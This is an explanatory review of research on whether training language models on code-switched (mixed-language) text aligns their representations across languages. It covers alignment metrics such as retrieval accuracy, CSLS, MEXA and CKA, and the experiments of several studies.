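# Whether code-switched training aligns a language model's internal representations across languages

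## What code-switched training is and why it might align languages

Code-switched training means training a language model on text that mixes two or more languages. People who speak several languages often produce such text. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 327 studies, puts the bilingual share of the world's population at about 43%, with another 13% speaking three languages. Some researchers train on mixed text so that a model can cope with bilingual users. Others hope that a model trained on sentences that mix English and Chinese, for example, will learn to represent a meaning the same way in both languages. If so, what the model learns from English examples, such as how to sort customer queries or refuse to help with a crime, might carry over to Chinese with little or no Chinese training data.

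### Representations, encoders and decoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises a token's vector using other tokens in the text. The vector at a given layer is the token's representation at that layer. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (Rooryck, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-2-small, trained from scratch, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. To represent a whole sentence, researchers usually average its token vectors or take the vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Two sentences count as close when their vectors point in nearly the same direction. Representational alignment is the degree to which translations get similar representations. One common score for it, retrieval accuracy, is the share of sentences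 whose nearest neighbour in the other language is their own translation.

Most models in this literature are encoders or decoders. An encoder such as BERT predicts hidden words in a sentence from the words on both sides. A decoder such as GPT predicts each next word using only the words before it. Encoders suit classifying and searching text, while decoders, which include today's chatbots, write it. The early studies of code-switched training mostly used encoders, usually multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer model trained on Wikipedia pages in 104 languages with one shared vocabulary of word pieces.

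In monolingual texts, such as Wikipedia articles, "music" appears among English words and 音乐 (Chinese for "music") among Chinese words, so nothing in the training task directly rewards the model for giving the two similar vectors. In principle, a model could predict both languages very well while keeping them in separate regions of its representation space. Training even puts some pressure on the model to separate them, since knowing which language a text is in rules out most of the vocabulary. Huang, Pohlmann and Beinborn (2026), in *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training*, point out that separate monolingual texts give the model an implicit signal of each example's language, and so a clearer boundary between languages than bilingual children encounter.

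Other factors pull the languages together. The same weights process all of them, and names, numerals and borrowed words appear in several. mBERT does transfer skills between languages, often surprisingly well. But *Multilingual Code-Switching for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Intent Prediction and Slot Filling* (Krishnan, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2021) plotted its representations of parallel sentences (translations of one another) in five languages and found that they clustered by language across all 12 layers.

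### Kinds of code-switched text

Code-switched text can mix languages within a sentence or between sentences. In *Improving Cross-lingual Representation for Semantic Retrieval with Code-switching*, Maimaiti, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replace two words of "I like music" with Chinese to get "我 like 音乐", which is word-level switching. Sentence-level switching changes language only between sentences, as in "I like music. 我每天都听。" ("I listen to it every day"). Some researchers switch phrases, which falls in between. The matrix language supplies a switched sentence's grammar, and the embedded language supplies the inserted words. English is the matrix language of "我 like 音乐" because the sentence started out in English, even though most of its words are now Chinese.

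Both examples replace the original word with a foreign one. Annotation keeps the original and adds the translation in parentheses after it, as in "I like music (音乐)". With replacement, the only clues to what 音乐 means are the surrounding words, whereas with annotation the best clue is the word "music", so the text works more like a dictionary entry.

Huang and colleagues describe two linguistic accounts of where speakers switch languages. In one, the matrix language sets the grammatical frame, and speakers mostly switch content words such as nouns and verbs. In the other, speakers switch only where the word orders of the two languages coincide. A program that swaps randomly chosen words using a bilingual dictionary follows neither constraint. Much of the research still uses synthetic text because natural code-switched writing is scarce, so results about "code-switched text" often concern text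 generated in one particular way.

### The proposed mechanism

*CoSDA-ML* (Qin, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gives perhaps the plainest explanation of why code-switched training should align languages. Replacing a word with its translation puts the two words in similar contexts, and training on those contexts should draw their vectors together. This argument yields predictions that an experiment can check.

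Suppose a program replaces "music" with 音乐 in a share $s$ of the English sentences that contain it. The model now meets "I listen to ___ every evening" and has to fill the gap. Sometimes the right answer is "music", sometimes 音乐. In a typical model the words around the gap produce a context vector $h$, every word $w$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $u_w$, and the probability of $w$ is

$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{\exp(h \cdot u_w)}{\sum_v \exp(h \cdot u_v)}.$$

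When the right answer is $w$, a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves $u_w$ by $\eta\,(1 - P(w \mid h))\,h$, which is to say towards the context vector. "Music" and 音乐 share their contexts, so training pulls both towards the same places. They also compete, since each step that raises one lowers the other a little. But consider a model that has come to fit the switched text perfectly. If $u$ and $u'$ are the vectors of "music" and 音乐, then for every English context in which the word can occur,

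$$h \cdot (u - u') = \log \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every context, so the difference between the two vectors does not distinguish these contexts from one another. It adds only a fixed offset that reflects how often the program switches.

The two words are also pulled together when the model uses 音乐 to predict its neighbours. The model does best at predicting "listen" or "evening" if 音乐 leads to the same predictions as "music" would, and the simplest way to achieve this is to give the two words similar vectors inside the network as well as at its output. In an encoder, 音乐 and the words on both sides of it help to predict each other, whereas in a decoder the words to the left predict 音乐, and 音乐 helps to predict only the words to its right.

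Meanwhile, 音乐 still appears among Chinese words in ordinary Chinese text. Because its vector has to work there too, training can also shift the vectors of other Chinese words toward the English ones. The languages should not merge completely, though, because a useful model still needs some trace of which language it is reading to continue an English text in English.

Two predictions follow. First, words that the program never switches should move towards their translations less than switched words do, though they may still move somewhat because of the bridge and because all words pass through the same weights. Second, inserting random foreign words should not help. If the program inserts Chinese words at random, 音乐 appears in the contexts of "music" no more often than in those of "gravel", so training does not pull it towards "music" in particular. The second prediction helps test a rival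 explanation, that mixed text works simply because documents are no longer each in a single language, in which case random words might work just as well. Rooryck and colleagues tested both predictions on small trilingual models, and both held, the first by a modest margin.

### The encoder studies of 2020 to 2024

Those tests came late. For several years researchers supported the mechanism with two-dimensional plots and with scores on tasks.

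Yang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Alternating Language Modeling for Cross-Lingual Pre-Training*, made code-switched sentences from parallel ones. They matched phrases with a word-alignment tool, then swapped phrases of fewer than five words until up to 30% of a sentence had changed language. They pretrained an encoder to predict hidden words in nearly 1.5 billion of these sentences. It scored slightly higher than XLM, an earlier cross-lingual encoder, with 29.22 against 28.88 on English–German translation (a standard score of overlap with a reference translation) and 75.6% against 75.1% on a 15-language test of whether one sentence follows from another. To compare representations, they reduced the vectors of Chinese and English words to two dimensions and plotted them. A line could separate the two languages in the baseline's plot, while the languages intermingled in the plot of their own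 model. But the baseline was a translation model with no pretraining, so the difference could as easily come from pretraining in general, or from the parallel sentences, as from the switching. A plot of XLM's vectors would have been a better comparison, but the paper does not include one.

Qin and colleagues made the method much easier to apply with CoSDA-ML, which needs only English training examples and bilingual dictionaries. It picks sentences at random, picks words within them, and replaces each word with its translation into a randomly chosen language. It makes new random choices for every training batch. Fine-tuning mBERT on this data raised its accuracy at identifying the intent of Thai requests (what the speaker wants) from 28.2% to 76.8%, with no Thai sentences in the training set. They also plotted the model's representations of 100 sentences for each of three intents. Representations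 from different languages hardly overlapped in plain mBERT but overlapped a good deal after code-switched training.

The gain in Thai is very large, but it is hard to say what produced it. The dictionaries covered the test languages, so Thai words could appear in training examples labelled with an intent. The model could therefore learn to associate particular Thai words with particular labels without aligning Thai and English more generally. Sentences with the same intent may also cluster in the plot because fine-tuning rewards the model for grouping sentences by intent, whether or not their meanings match. The plotting method, t-SNE, preserves neighbourhoods at the expense of distances, so the plot is not a reliable measure of how far apart the representations are.

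Krishnan and colleagues addressed the first of these problems by keeping all eight test languages out of the switching. They took English requests about flights, machine-translated parts of them into other languages chosen at random, and fine-tuned mBERT on the result. Average intent accuracy in the test languages rose from 83.2% with English-only training to 85.9% with word-level switching and 87.1% with switching by chunks (short phrases). The gains were largest in languages far from English, such as Hindi and Turkish. The model had seen no task examples containing words from the test languages, so these gains are better evidence of a general change in the model.

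However, in the same experiment, translating each request whole, so that no sentence mixed languages, gave 86.0%, about as much as word-level switching. Shared context within a sentence cannot explain that result. The augmented training sets were also several times larger than the English-only one. The plot of mBERT's clustered representations was made before this training, and the evidence that training reduced the clustering was the task scores.

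In *Toward the Limitation of Code-Switching in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Feng, Li and Koehn (2022) found that plain word replacement made mBERT slightly worse at tasks that label every word, by an average of 0.14 points on part-of-speech tagging and 1.31 on named-entity recognition. They attributed the losses to grammatical incoherence, and more replacement did more harm. When they rebuilt each switched word's vector from the vectors of the English sentence it came from, the losses became gains of 1.13 and 0.77 points over mBERT. They also plotted the tokens of a few sentences in one dimension, and the switched words sat apart from the words around them. The plot shows the distance between a word and the rest of its sentence, so it doesn't test the proposed alignment mechanism, which concerns the distance between a word and its translation.

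Maimaiti and colleagues, working on customer-service search for Alibaba's shopping sites, came closest to a direct measurement, because their system ranks stored questions by the similarity of their vectors to a customer's query. On average, the right question was among the top 30 results 76.6% of the time with no switched words, 79.3% with 10% switched, and 77.8% with 50%. But the training also included a loss that pulled each query towards its matching question and away from the others, and the model was then fine-tuned on the search task, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of switching. The queries and stored questions were also not translations of each other. In a separate test on translated sentences, the system beat all of its competitors in each of 11 languages, but the competitors were different models, and they reported no result on this test for their own system without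 switching.

### Two links

Most of these studies trained models on code-switched text, found better scores in other languages, and attributed the improvement to closer representations. The scores alone cannot establish that explanation. Code-switched training might improve a Thai classifier by teaching it Thai keywords, or by making it less sensitive to odd input, without much changing the distance between the representations of translations. It could also bring those representations closer together without changing the model's behavior.

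Each link in the chain therefore needs its own test. The first link is between code-switched training and representational alignment. To test it, an experimenter trains two models on text that differs only in its code-switching, then uses the full vectors to measure how close translations are in each model.

The second link runs from representational alignment to cross-lingual transfer, meaning performance or behaviour in one language that results from training in another. A correlation between alignment and performance across languages is easy to find but hard to interpret, because a language with plenty of training text is likely to be well aligned with English and also handled well by the model. Transfer can also include behaviour learned in safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests or avoid toxic output. If developers do this training largely in English, the second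 link bears on whether a model that refuses a request in English will refuse its translation into Swahili.

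## How alignment between languages is measured

To measure representational alignment, researchers feed a model parallel sentences and compare the vectors that come out. Let $x_i$ be the vector for the $i$-th sentence in language A and $y_i$ the vector for its translation in language B, with $n$ sentences in all. Many studies take their sentences from FLORES, a collection of about 2,000 English sentences from Wikimedia sites with human-checked translations into some 200 languages. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

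$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i \cdot y_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|y_j\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Computing it for every combination gives an $n \times n$ table, with translation pairs on the diagonal and unrelated pairs everywhere else. Several of the common measures are summaries of this table, and they can disagree badly about the same model.

### Average similarity

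The obvious summary is the mean of the diagonal, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ii}$, which is the average cosine similarity of translations. But this mean can be high without alignment, because even unrelated sentences have high cosine similarities. As Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can you map it to English?*, the vectors inside a language model tend to crowd into a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy.

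Training can raise the cosine similarity between translations without aligning them better, as a toy model shows. Suppose every sentence vector is the sum of two perpendicular parts: one of length 3 that all sentences share, and one of length 1 that carries the sentence's own meaning. If the own parts of two sentences have cosine similarity $t$, the whole vectors have cosine similarity $(9+t)/10$. Unrelated sentences, with $t = 0$, score 0.90, and translations whose own parts agree only halfway, with $t = 0.5$, score 0.95. If training stretches the shared part to length 5 and changes nothing else, the formula becomes $(25+t)/26$. The translations then score 0.98, but the unrelated sentences also rise, to 0.96.

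Real models behave much like this. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R, a multilingual encoder, to bring translations together. Spanish and English translations already had a similarity of about 0.98 before this training, so there was almost no room for improvement. In *MEXA*, Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024) measured how similar sentences in each of 116 languages were, on average, to their English translations and to unrelated English sentences. Across languages, the two averages correlated at 0.92 in one model and 0.91 in another, so a high score for a language mostly meant that its sentences were close to English sentences in general.

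The cosine gap subtracts the similarity of unrelated pairs:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ii} - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} s_{ij}.$$

Some researchers use a version that needs less computation and gives each sentence a single mismatched partner. In the toy model, the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02 when the shared part grows. This is not a false gain but a false loss, since the own parts have not changed and translations still score higher than unrelated pairs. Gaps from two models are therefore hard to compare if one is more anisotropic than the other. Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser (2024), in the survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment*, advise normalising by the average similarity in the space. Park, Yoon and Lee, in *Code-Switching Reveals Anchor Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, make such a correction separately for each model and layer.

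Centroid distance is the distance between the average vector of language A and the average vector of language B, and it is calculated without the table. It is small when the two languages occupy the same region. It can detect the kind of clustering by language that Krishnan and colleagues saw in mBERT. However, it does not depend on which sentences are translations of each other, so shuffling the Chinese sentences would not change it.

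### Retrieval

Retrieval accuracy, or P@1 (precision at rank 1), depends only on which similarity in each row or column is the largest. Searching from A to B, it is

$$\text{acc}_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j s_{ij} = i\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Researchers often average the accuracies of the two search directions. Stretching the shared part in the toy model does not affect P@1, because it leaves the order of the similarities intact.

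Three sentence pairs are enough to show how far P@1 can part from average similarity. Rows stand for sentences in language A, and columns for sentences in language B:

$$\text{before: }\begin{pmatrix} 0.40 & 0.20 & 0.20\\ 0.20 & 0.40 & 0.20\\ 0.20 & 0.20 & 0.40\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{after: }\begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.85 & 0.70\\ 0.75 & 0.80 & 0.85\\ 0.85 & 0.70 & 0.80\end{pmatrix}$$

Training has doubled the similarity of translations, from 0.40 to 0.80. But the average for unrelated pairs has risen from 0.20 to 0.78, so the cosine gap has shrunk from 0.20 to about 0.02. Every row and every column now contains an unrelated pair at 0.85, which scores higher than the translation, so P@1 has fallen from 100% to 0% in both directions. In practice, Huang and colleagues found that similarity rose while retrieval fell in some of their English–Chinese models.

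Retrieval has a problem of its own, called hubness, in which a few sentences are the nearest neighbours of many others. Take this table:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.80 & 0.85 & 0.60\\ 0.60 & 0.90 & 0.60\\ 0.60 & 0.85 & 0.80\end{pmatrix}$$

The second sentence in language B is a hub. All three sentences in A have it as their nearest neighbour, so searching from A to B succeeds only once in three tries. Searching from B to A, down the columns, succeeds every time. A correction called cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS) makes a deduction for sentences that are close to many others. Write $r_B(i)$ for the average similarity of sentence $i$ in language A to its $k$ nearest neighbours in B, and $r_A(j)$ for that of sentence $j$ in language B to its $k$ nearest neighbours in A. The corrected similarity is

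$$c_{ij} = 2s_{ij} - r_B(i) - r_A(j).$$

The hub has many close neighbours, so its deduction is large. With $k = 2$, the deductions for the first row and the first two columns are $r_B(1) = 0.825$, $r_A(1) = 0.70$ and $r_A(2) = 0.875$. The first sentence's translation then scores $1.60 - 0.825 - 0.70 = 0.075$ and the hub scores $1.70 - 0.825 - 0.875 = 0$. The translation now ranks above the hub, and P@1 rises to 100% in both directions. Rooryck and colleagues apply this correction with $k = 10$.

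CSLS would not fix the problem in the "after" table from the earlier example. Each sentence in B is the nearest neighbour of exactly one sentence in A, so the table has no hub, and CSLS subtracts the same amount from every score.

Accuracy also depends on search direction in large models. In *From Neurons to Semantics*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on Tatoeba, a collection of short everyday sentences. For languages with plenty of training data, searches from English found the translation 24% of the time, and searches into English found it 55% of the time. Only 17% of pairs were matched in both directions. The researchers attribute the gap to richer representations of English, but hubs among the non-English sentences could produce the same pattern. When a paper reports only one direction, it may be the one with the higher score.

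P@1 also counts a near miss as a complete failure. In Rooryck and colleagues' models without code-switched training, English–Chinese retrieval succeeded only about 5% of the time, but the correct translation had a median rank of 105 among 997 candidates, compared with 499 expected by chance. English and Chinese were already roughly aligned in these models, though P@1 barely reflected this.

MEXA, the score that Kargaran and colleagues introduced, is stricter than P@1:

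$$\text{MEXA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[s_{ii} > \max_{j \neq i}\{s_{ij}, s_{ji}\}\right].$$

MEXA counts a pair only if its similarity is the highest in both its row and its column, meaning that each sentence retrieves the other. In a random $n \times n$ table, a pair meets this condition with probability $1/(2n-1)$, or 0.5% for 100 sentences. Kargaran and colleagues use 100 sentences for speed and calculate that the probability of at least 5% of pairs counting by chance is 0.00016. They also report that MEXA correlates strongly with a model's task performance in each language.

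MEXA seems vulnerable to hubs, although Kargaran and colleagues say it avoids hubness because it does not use the absolute values of the similarities. Plain P@1 does not use them either, and hubs still distort it. In the hub example above, MEXA is 33% because the hub's similarity of 0.85 exceeds the translation's 0.80 in the first and third rows. Comparing similarities within a row or column deals with anisotropy, but hubs need a further correction such as CSLS.

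### Comparing the shape of two languages

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how each language arranges its own sentences. First subtract each language's average vector from all of its sentence vectors, which removes the shared part that causes anisotropy. Then make a table $K$ for language A, in which $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of sentences $i$ and $j$, and a table $L$ with the same figures for their translations in language B. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity of these two tables:

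$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Alignment is high if, for example, the model's representations of English sentences about football are close to each other and far from those of sentences about taxes, and the same is true of the Chinese translations.

CKA doesn't compare English vectors directly with Chinese ones, so rotating every Chinese vector by 90 degrees would leave it unchanged but ruin retrieval. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) computed CKA on parallel sentences between every pair of nine models, each trained on a single language. The average was 0.72, although the models had never shared a space in which translations could be close. A high CKA between English and Chinese in a bilingual model therefore doesn't establish that translations have similar vectors. It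 suggests that some rotation could bring them together, and Zhou and colleagues found that a rotation fitted on parallel sentences could map one model's vectors onto another's.

When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the sentences so that none was paired with its translation, CKA fell to 0.15 rather than zero, because in a finite sample even unrelated sets of vectors are slightly similar by chance. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, uses an estimator that corrects for this bias. Zhou and colleagues also cite earlier findings that a few directions with high variance can dominate CKA, and that wider and deeper networks inflate it.

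Representational similarity analysis (RSA) rests on the same idea but uses only ranks. In its cross-lingual form, it lists the cosine similarity of every pair of sentences within language A, makes the matching list for their translations in B, and takes the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists:

$$\text{RSA} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{\cos(x_i,x_j)\}_{i<j},\ \{\cos(y_i,y_j)\}_{i<j}\big).$$

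Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is less sensitive to a few extreme values than centered kernel alignment (CKA). But like CKA, RSA gives the same score when one language's representations are rotated, so it cannot detect that kind of misalignment.

CKA and RSA can also refer to other comparisons. Huang and colleagues use CKA to compare a model that had code-switched training with one that didn't, using each model's vectors for the same sentences in the same language. A low value means that code-switching has reorganised the model's representation of that language, which could improve or worsen its alignment with English. Their RSA also compares two models. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) introduces SoftCKA, which does compare languages but works on individual tokens to lose less information.

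### Weak and strong alignment

The retrieval measures above all use candidates in one language, but a search engine for restaurant reviews may have to rank Thai and Arabic reviews in a single list. For such cases, *LAReQA* (Roy, Constant and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes weak alignment from strong alignment. Under weak alignment, for any item in language A, the nearest item in language B is the most relevant one in B. Under strong alignment, all relevant items are closer to it than all irrelevant ones, whatever their language, so an English question must be closer to the right answer in Thai than to a wrong answer in English.

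Hämmerl and colleagues turn these definitions into formulas for translation pairs:

$$\text{weak: } s(x_i,y_i) > \max_{j\neq i} s(x_i,y_j) \qquad \text{strong: } s(x_i,y_i) > \max_{j\neq i} s(x_i,x_j).$$

P@1 with plain cosine similarity is the share of sentences that meet the weak condition. The formula for the strong condition includes only competing sentences in the same language, but the accompanying text also requires the translation to be the nearest neighbour overall, so a full test has to check both conditions.

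Strong alignment is much harder to achieve. Roy and colleagues fine-tuned mBERT on questions and answers in 11 languages. When each training question was paired with an answer in the same language, the model scored 0.23 at finding answers in a mixed-language pool, on a scale where 1 means all the right answers are ranked first. It ranked wrong answers in the question's language above right answers in other languages. When training pairs could mix languages, the score rose to 0.66, but this model did worse than others at finding answers in the question's own language.

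Hämmerl and colleagues doubt that strong alignment is a sensible goal, because reaching it may require removing language-specific information that a model needs. They also point out that a classifier can give weight to the features that languages share and ignore the rest, so transfer may work without strong alignment.

Veitsman and colleagues define strong and weak alignment differently from Roy and colleagues. Their strong alignment holds if a sentence is more similar to its translation than to an unrelated sentence by a margin $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ over random choices of both the translation and the unrelated sentence. Their weak alignment is a correlation between how related two texts are in meaning and how similar their vectors are. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, strong alignment allows one in a hundred random unrelated sentences to be more similar than the translation.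 Among 999 unrelated sentences, that is about ten on average, so retrieval could fail nearly every time. A model can therefore be strongly aligned by this definition without being even weakly aligned by Roy and colleagues' definition. Rooryck and colleagues and Huang and colleagues test retrieval among candidates in one language, so their results concern weak alignment in Roy and colleagues' sense.

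### Layers, pooling and candidates

All of these measures require choosing a layer. In Llama models, Kargaran and colleagues found low MEXA scores in the first layers and higher ones in the middle. For *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 16-layer bilingual decoders and varied how they divided a fixed vocabulary of 64,000 word pieces among languages. Alignment in the early and middle layers was far higher with a vocabulary built for five languages than with one built for 419. For English and German, MEXA first reached 0.90 at layer 11 with the five-language vocabulary and at layer 13 with the larger set of languages. Scores in the later layers were high with both vocabularies. An earlier study that examined only the output layer had found no effect of vocabulary on retrieval, and von Rad and colleagues think its choice of layer helps to explain why.

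Checking only the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, can also miss differences in deeper layers. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *Double Trouble* with 40 small decoders, some trained on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. To compare two models, they found the rotation that best matched the vectors of 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. English-only and bilingual models differed little in the token embeddings. They differed more in deeper layers, with a peak in the middle on average, even though the researchers fitted a new rotation at each layer. The experiment compares English with English, so it does not measure alignment between languages, but comparing only the input vectors of "music" and 音乐 could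 miss deeper differences in the same way.

Studies differ in which layers they measure. Rooryck and colleagues average their main retrieval scores over layers 6 to 11 of 12, Veitsman and colleagues measure distances at layers 4, 8 and 12, and *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) computes CKA at the last layer. Even when every layer is scored, the result depends on how the scores are combined. Averaged over languages, the MEXA score of Llama 3.1 8B is 0.40 using the mean over layers and 0.65 using the best layer.

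The measurement also depends on pooling, the step that combines a sentence's token vectors into one sentence vector. In a decoder, each token's vector reflects only that token and the ones before it. The first token's vector therefore reflects almost none of the sentence, yet a plain average gives it the same weight as the last. One alternative is to weight each token by its position, so that the tokens of a four-token sentence get weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Another is to use only the last token's vector. Kargaran and colleagues got weaker results with this second method on Bible verses, and suspect that models had memorised the verses, so that the last vector mostly reflected the next memorised word.

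Zhou and colleagues show how much the choice of pooling method can change a score. On the same models and sentences, CKA was 0.72 with plain averaging, 0.78 with position weights, and 0.38 when they compared individual words with their translations. Rooryck and colleagues use plain averages in decoders, as do Huang and colleagues. This is not ideal, but it affects their baselines as well.

Finally, P@1 depends on the number of candidates. Random guessing scores 9% among 11 candidates and 0.1% among 1,000. A good model's score can also drop sharply. If the correct translation outranks each wrong candidate 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, P@1 is $0.999^{10}$, or 99%, among 11 candidates, but $0.999^{999}$, or 37%, among 1,000. In an extreme case, Ravisankar and colleagues measure alignment on single test questions with two answer options. Each question supplies only two mismatched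 pairs across languages, so a model can easily pass by luck.

Accuracy also depends on the kind of sentences being searched. Searching from English with the same Llama model, Huang, Ye and colleagues got 90% on FLORES for well-resourced languages, compared with the 24% on Tatoeba. They attribute the difference to Tatoeba's many similar sentences, which make the correct translation harder to pick out.

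### What a before-and-after test needs

Measuring the effect of code-switched training first requires a matched baseline model trained without code-switching. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself is not enough, because further training on two languages might align them even without code-switching. Rooryck and colleagues train their baselines on the same documents in the original languages, with nearly the same amount of text.

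The right quantity to match is not always obvious, though. Replacing English words with Chinese ones gives the model less English and more Chinese, even if the total amount of text stays fixed. Mukherjee and colleagues faced a similar problem with their bilingual models. When they gave a bilingual model and its comparison model the same amount of English, the typical difference between the two, beyond ordinary variation, was 0.16 on their scale. When they matched total training instead, so that the bilingual model saw half as much English, the difference was 0.53.

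Researchers train models with several random seeds to account for ordinary variation between runs. A seed determines a model's starting weights and often the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different representations. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract the average difference between such runs from every result. Rooryck and colleagues use eight seeds per condition, and Huang and colleagues use three.

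A test also needs unrelated pairs as a control, processed exactly as the translations are. These can be random pairs for cosine similarity, or a shuffled list for CKA, like the one Zhou and colleagues used. The experimenter should choose the layer and pooling method in advance, or report results for all layers.

The last requirement is more than one measure. Rooryck and colleagues applied five of them to the same models, each trained in stages on either switched or unswitched text:

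| Measure | English–Chinese, no switching | English–Chinese, switching | English–Dutch, no switching | English–Dutch, switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P@1 with CSLS | 7% | 68% | 84% | 91% |
| MEXA | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Cosine gap | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Linear CKA | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Centroid distance (lower is closer) | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The MEXA figures are the best scores over all layers. The other figures come from the layer where retrieval in the switched model peaks, which somewhat favours that model. For English and Chinese, all five measures improve, but by very different amounts. Retrieval goes from almost always failing to succeeding in two cases out of three, while CKA rises by only 0.07 because the two languages were already arranged fairly similarly inside the model. For English and Dutch, four measures improve slightly but centroid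 distance gets worse, so on that measure alone, switching would seem to have pushed the two languages apart.

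## Adding and removing code-switched text in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

Web pages often mix languages. A Chinese page may include an English software name, song lyric or technical term. Such pages might help explain why models trained mostly on English handle other languages as well as they do. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating and Scaling up Code-Switching for Multilingual Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this by removing natural code-switching from a training corpus and, in separate experiments, adding synthetic code-switching.

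The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million tokens of Chinese, a ratio of 100 to 1. A model trained on so little Chinese has to get much of its knowledge from English, so any effect of code-switched text on transfer between the languages should be easy to see.

### Removing natural switching

Wang and colleagues replaced the Chinese documents that contained English with documents that had no code-switching. They counted a document as code-switched if it contained even one English word, so they removed pages that merely mention WiFi as well as pages that alternate between the two languages.

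Replacing code-switched documents can change a corpus in other ways, for example if the new documents are worse written. The researchers therefore made a control corpus in which they kept the code-switched documents and replaced others. If replacement alone caused the damage, the model trained on the control corpus would show damage too.

Compared with this control, the model without switched documents did much worse. MEXA, the share of translation pairs in which each sentence retrieves the other, fell from 0.66 to 0.43. Average benchmark accuracy fell from 37.9% to 32.8%. Perplexity on Chinese text, which measures how badly a model predicts each next token, rose from 40.5 to 66.0. For a text of $N$ tokens, perplexity is

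$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

so a perplexity of 40.5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 40 or so equally likely tokens. The rise to 66.0 means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by almost 40%.

The control does not rule out a difference in topic. Chinese pages with English words in them are probably more often about software, science, business or foreign products than other Chinese pages are. The control model's training data kept all of these pages, while the other model's data lost their subject matter along with their English words. Some of the fall in accuracy could come from the missing subject matter. A stricter test would keep the same pages and translate their English words into Chinese.

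The rise in perplexity also makes the fall in MEXA harder to interpret. A model that has learned Chinese badly will represent Chinese sentences badly, and those representations will be harder to match with English ones. Poorer Chinese could therefore lower both MEXA and benchmark accuracy, even if neither affects the other.

### Adding synthetic switching

For the opposite experiment, Wang and colleagues used language models to generate code-switched text, which they call SynCS. They switched either words or whole sentences, and either replaced the original with the translation or added the translation beside it as an annotation. They compared these types of switching and mixtures of them, then increased the synthetic text to as much as 2 billion tokens, more than three times the amount of Chinese text in the original corpus.

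Replacement worked better than annotation, and only replacement visibly changed the plotted representations. This fits the proposed mechanism, since annotation lets a model predict the translation from the original word instead of from the context. A plot is weak evidence of closeness, for the same reasons as in the encoder studies, but replacement also had better task scores.

The most informative comparison is between a model given 2,000 million tokens of the best SynCS mix and one given 2,000 million tokens of ordinary Chinese:

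| Measure | Best SynCS mix | Ordinary Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 45.7% | 43.0% |
| Chinese XNLI after English-only fine-tuning | 70.8% | 67.3% |
| Chinese perplexity (lower is better) | 34.1 | 29.0 |

XNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models learned this task from English examples alone, so their Chinese scores directly measure transfer. Adding code-switched text raised the Chinese score by 3.5 points, even though it also raised perplexity on Chinese, meaning the model predicted Chinese text less well. Better modeling of Chinese therefore can't explain the improvement, although it could explain the result of the removal experiment.

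Better content might explain some of it, though. Wang, Lu and colleagues, in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, translated educational English web pages into nine languages and found that the translations contribute a good deal to pretraining quality. Code-switched text can likewise bring English subject matter into Chinese, and that subject matter may be more useful than what ordinary Chinese pages cover. Training a model on fully translated documents, as Rooryck and colleagues did on a much smaller scale for one of their controls, would help separate the effect of the content from that of the mixing.

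### Whether alignment causes the transfer

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, representational alignment and transfer both fall when natural code-switched text is removed and both rise when synthetic code-switched text is added. This could be because switching aligns the representations and alignment then produces transfer, or because switching improves the two separately, for example if the gain on XNLI came from extra Chinese vocabulary. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing alignment by some means other than switching and checking whether transfer also changes.

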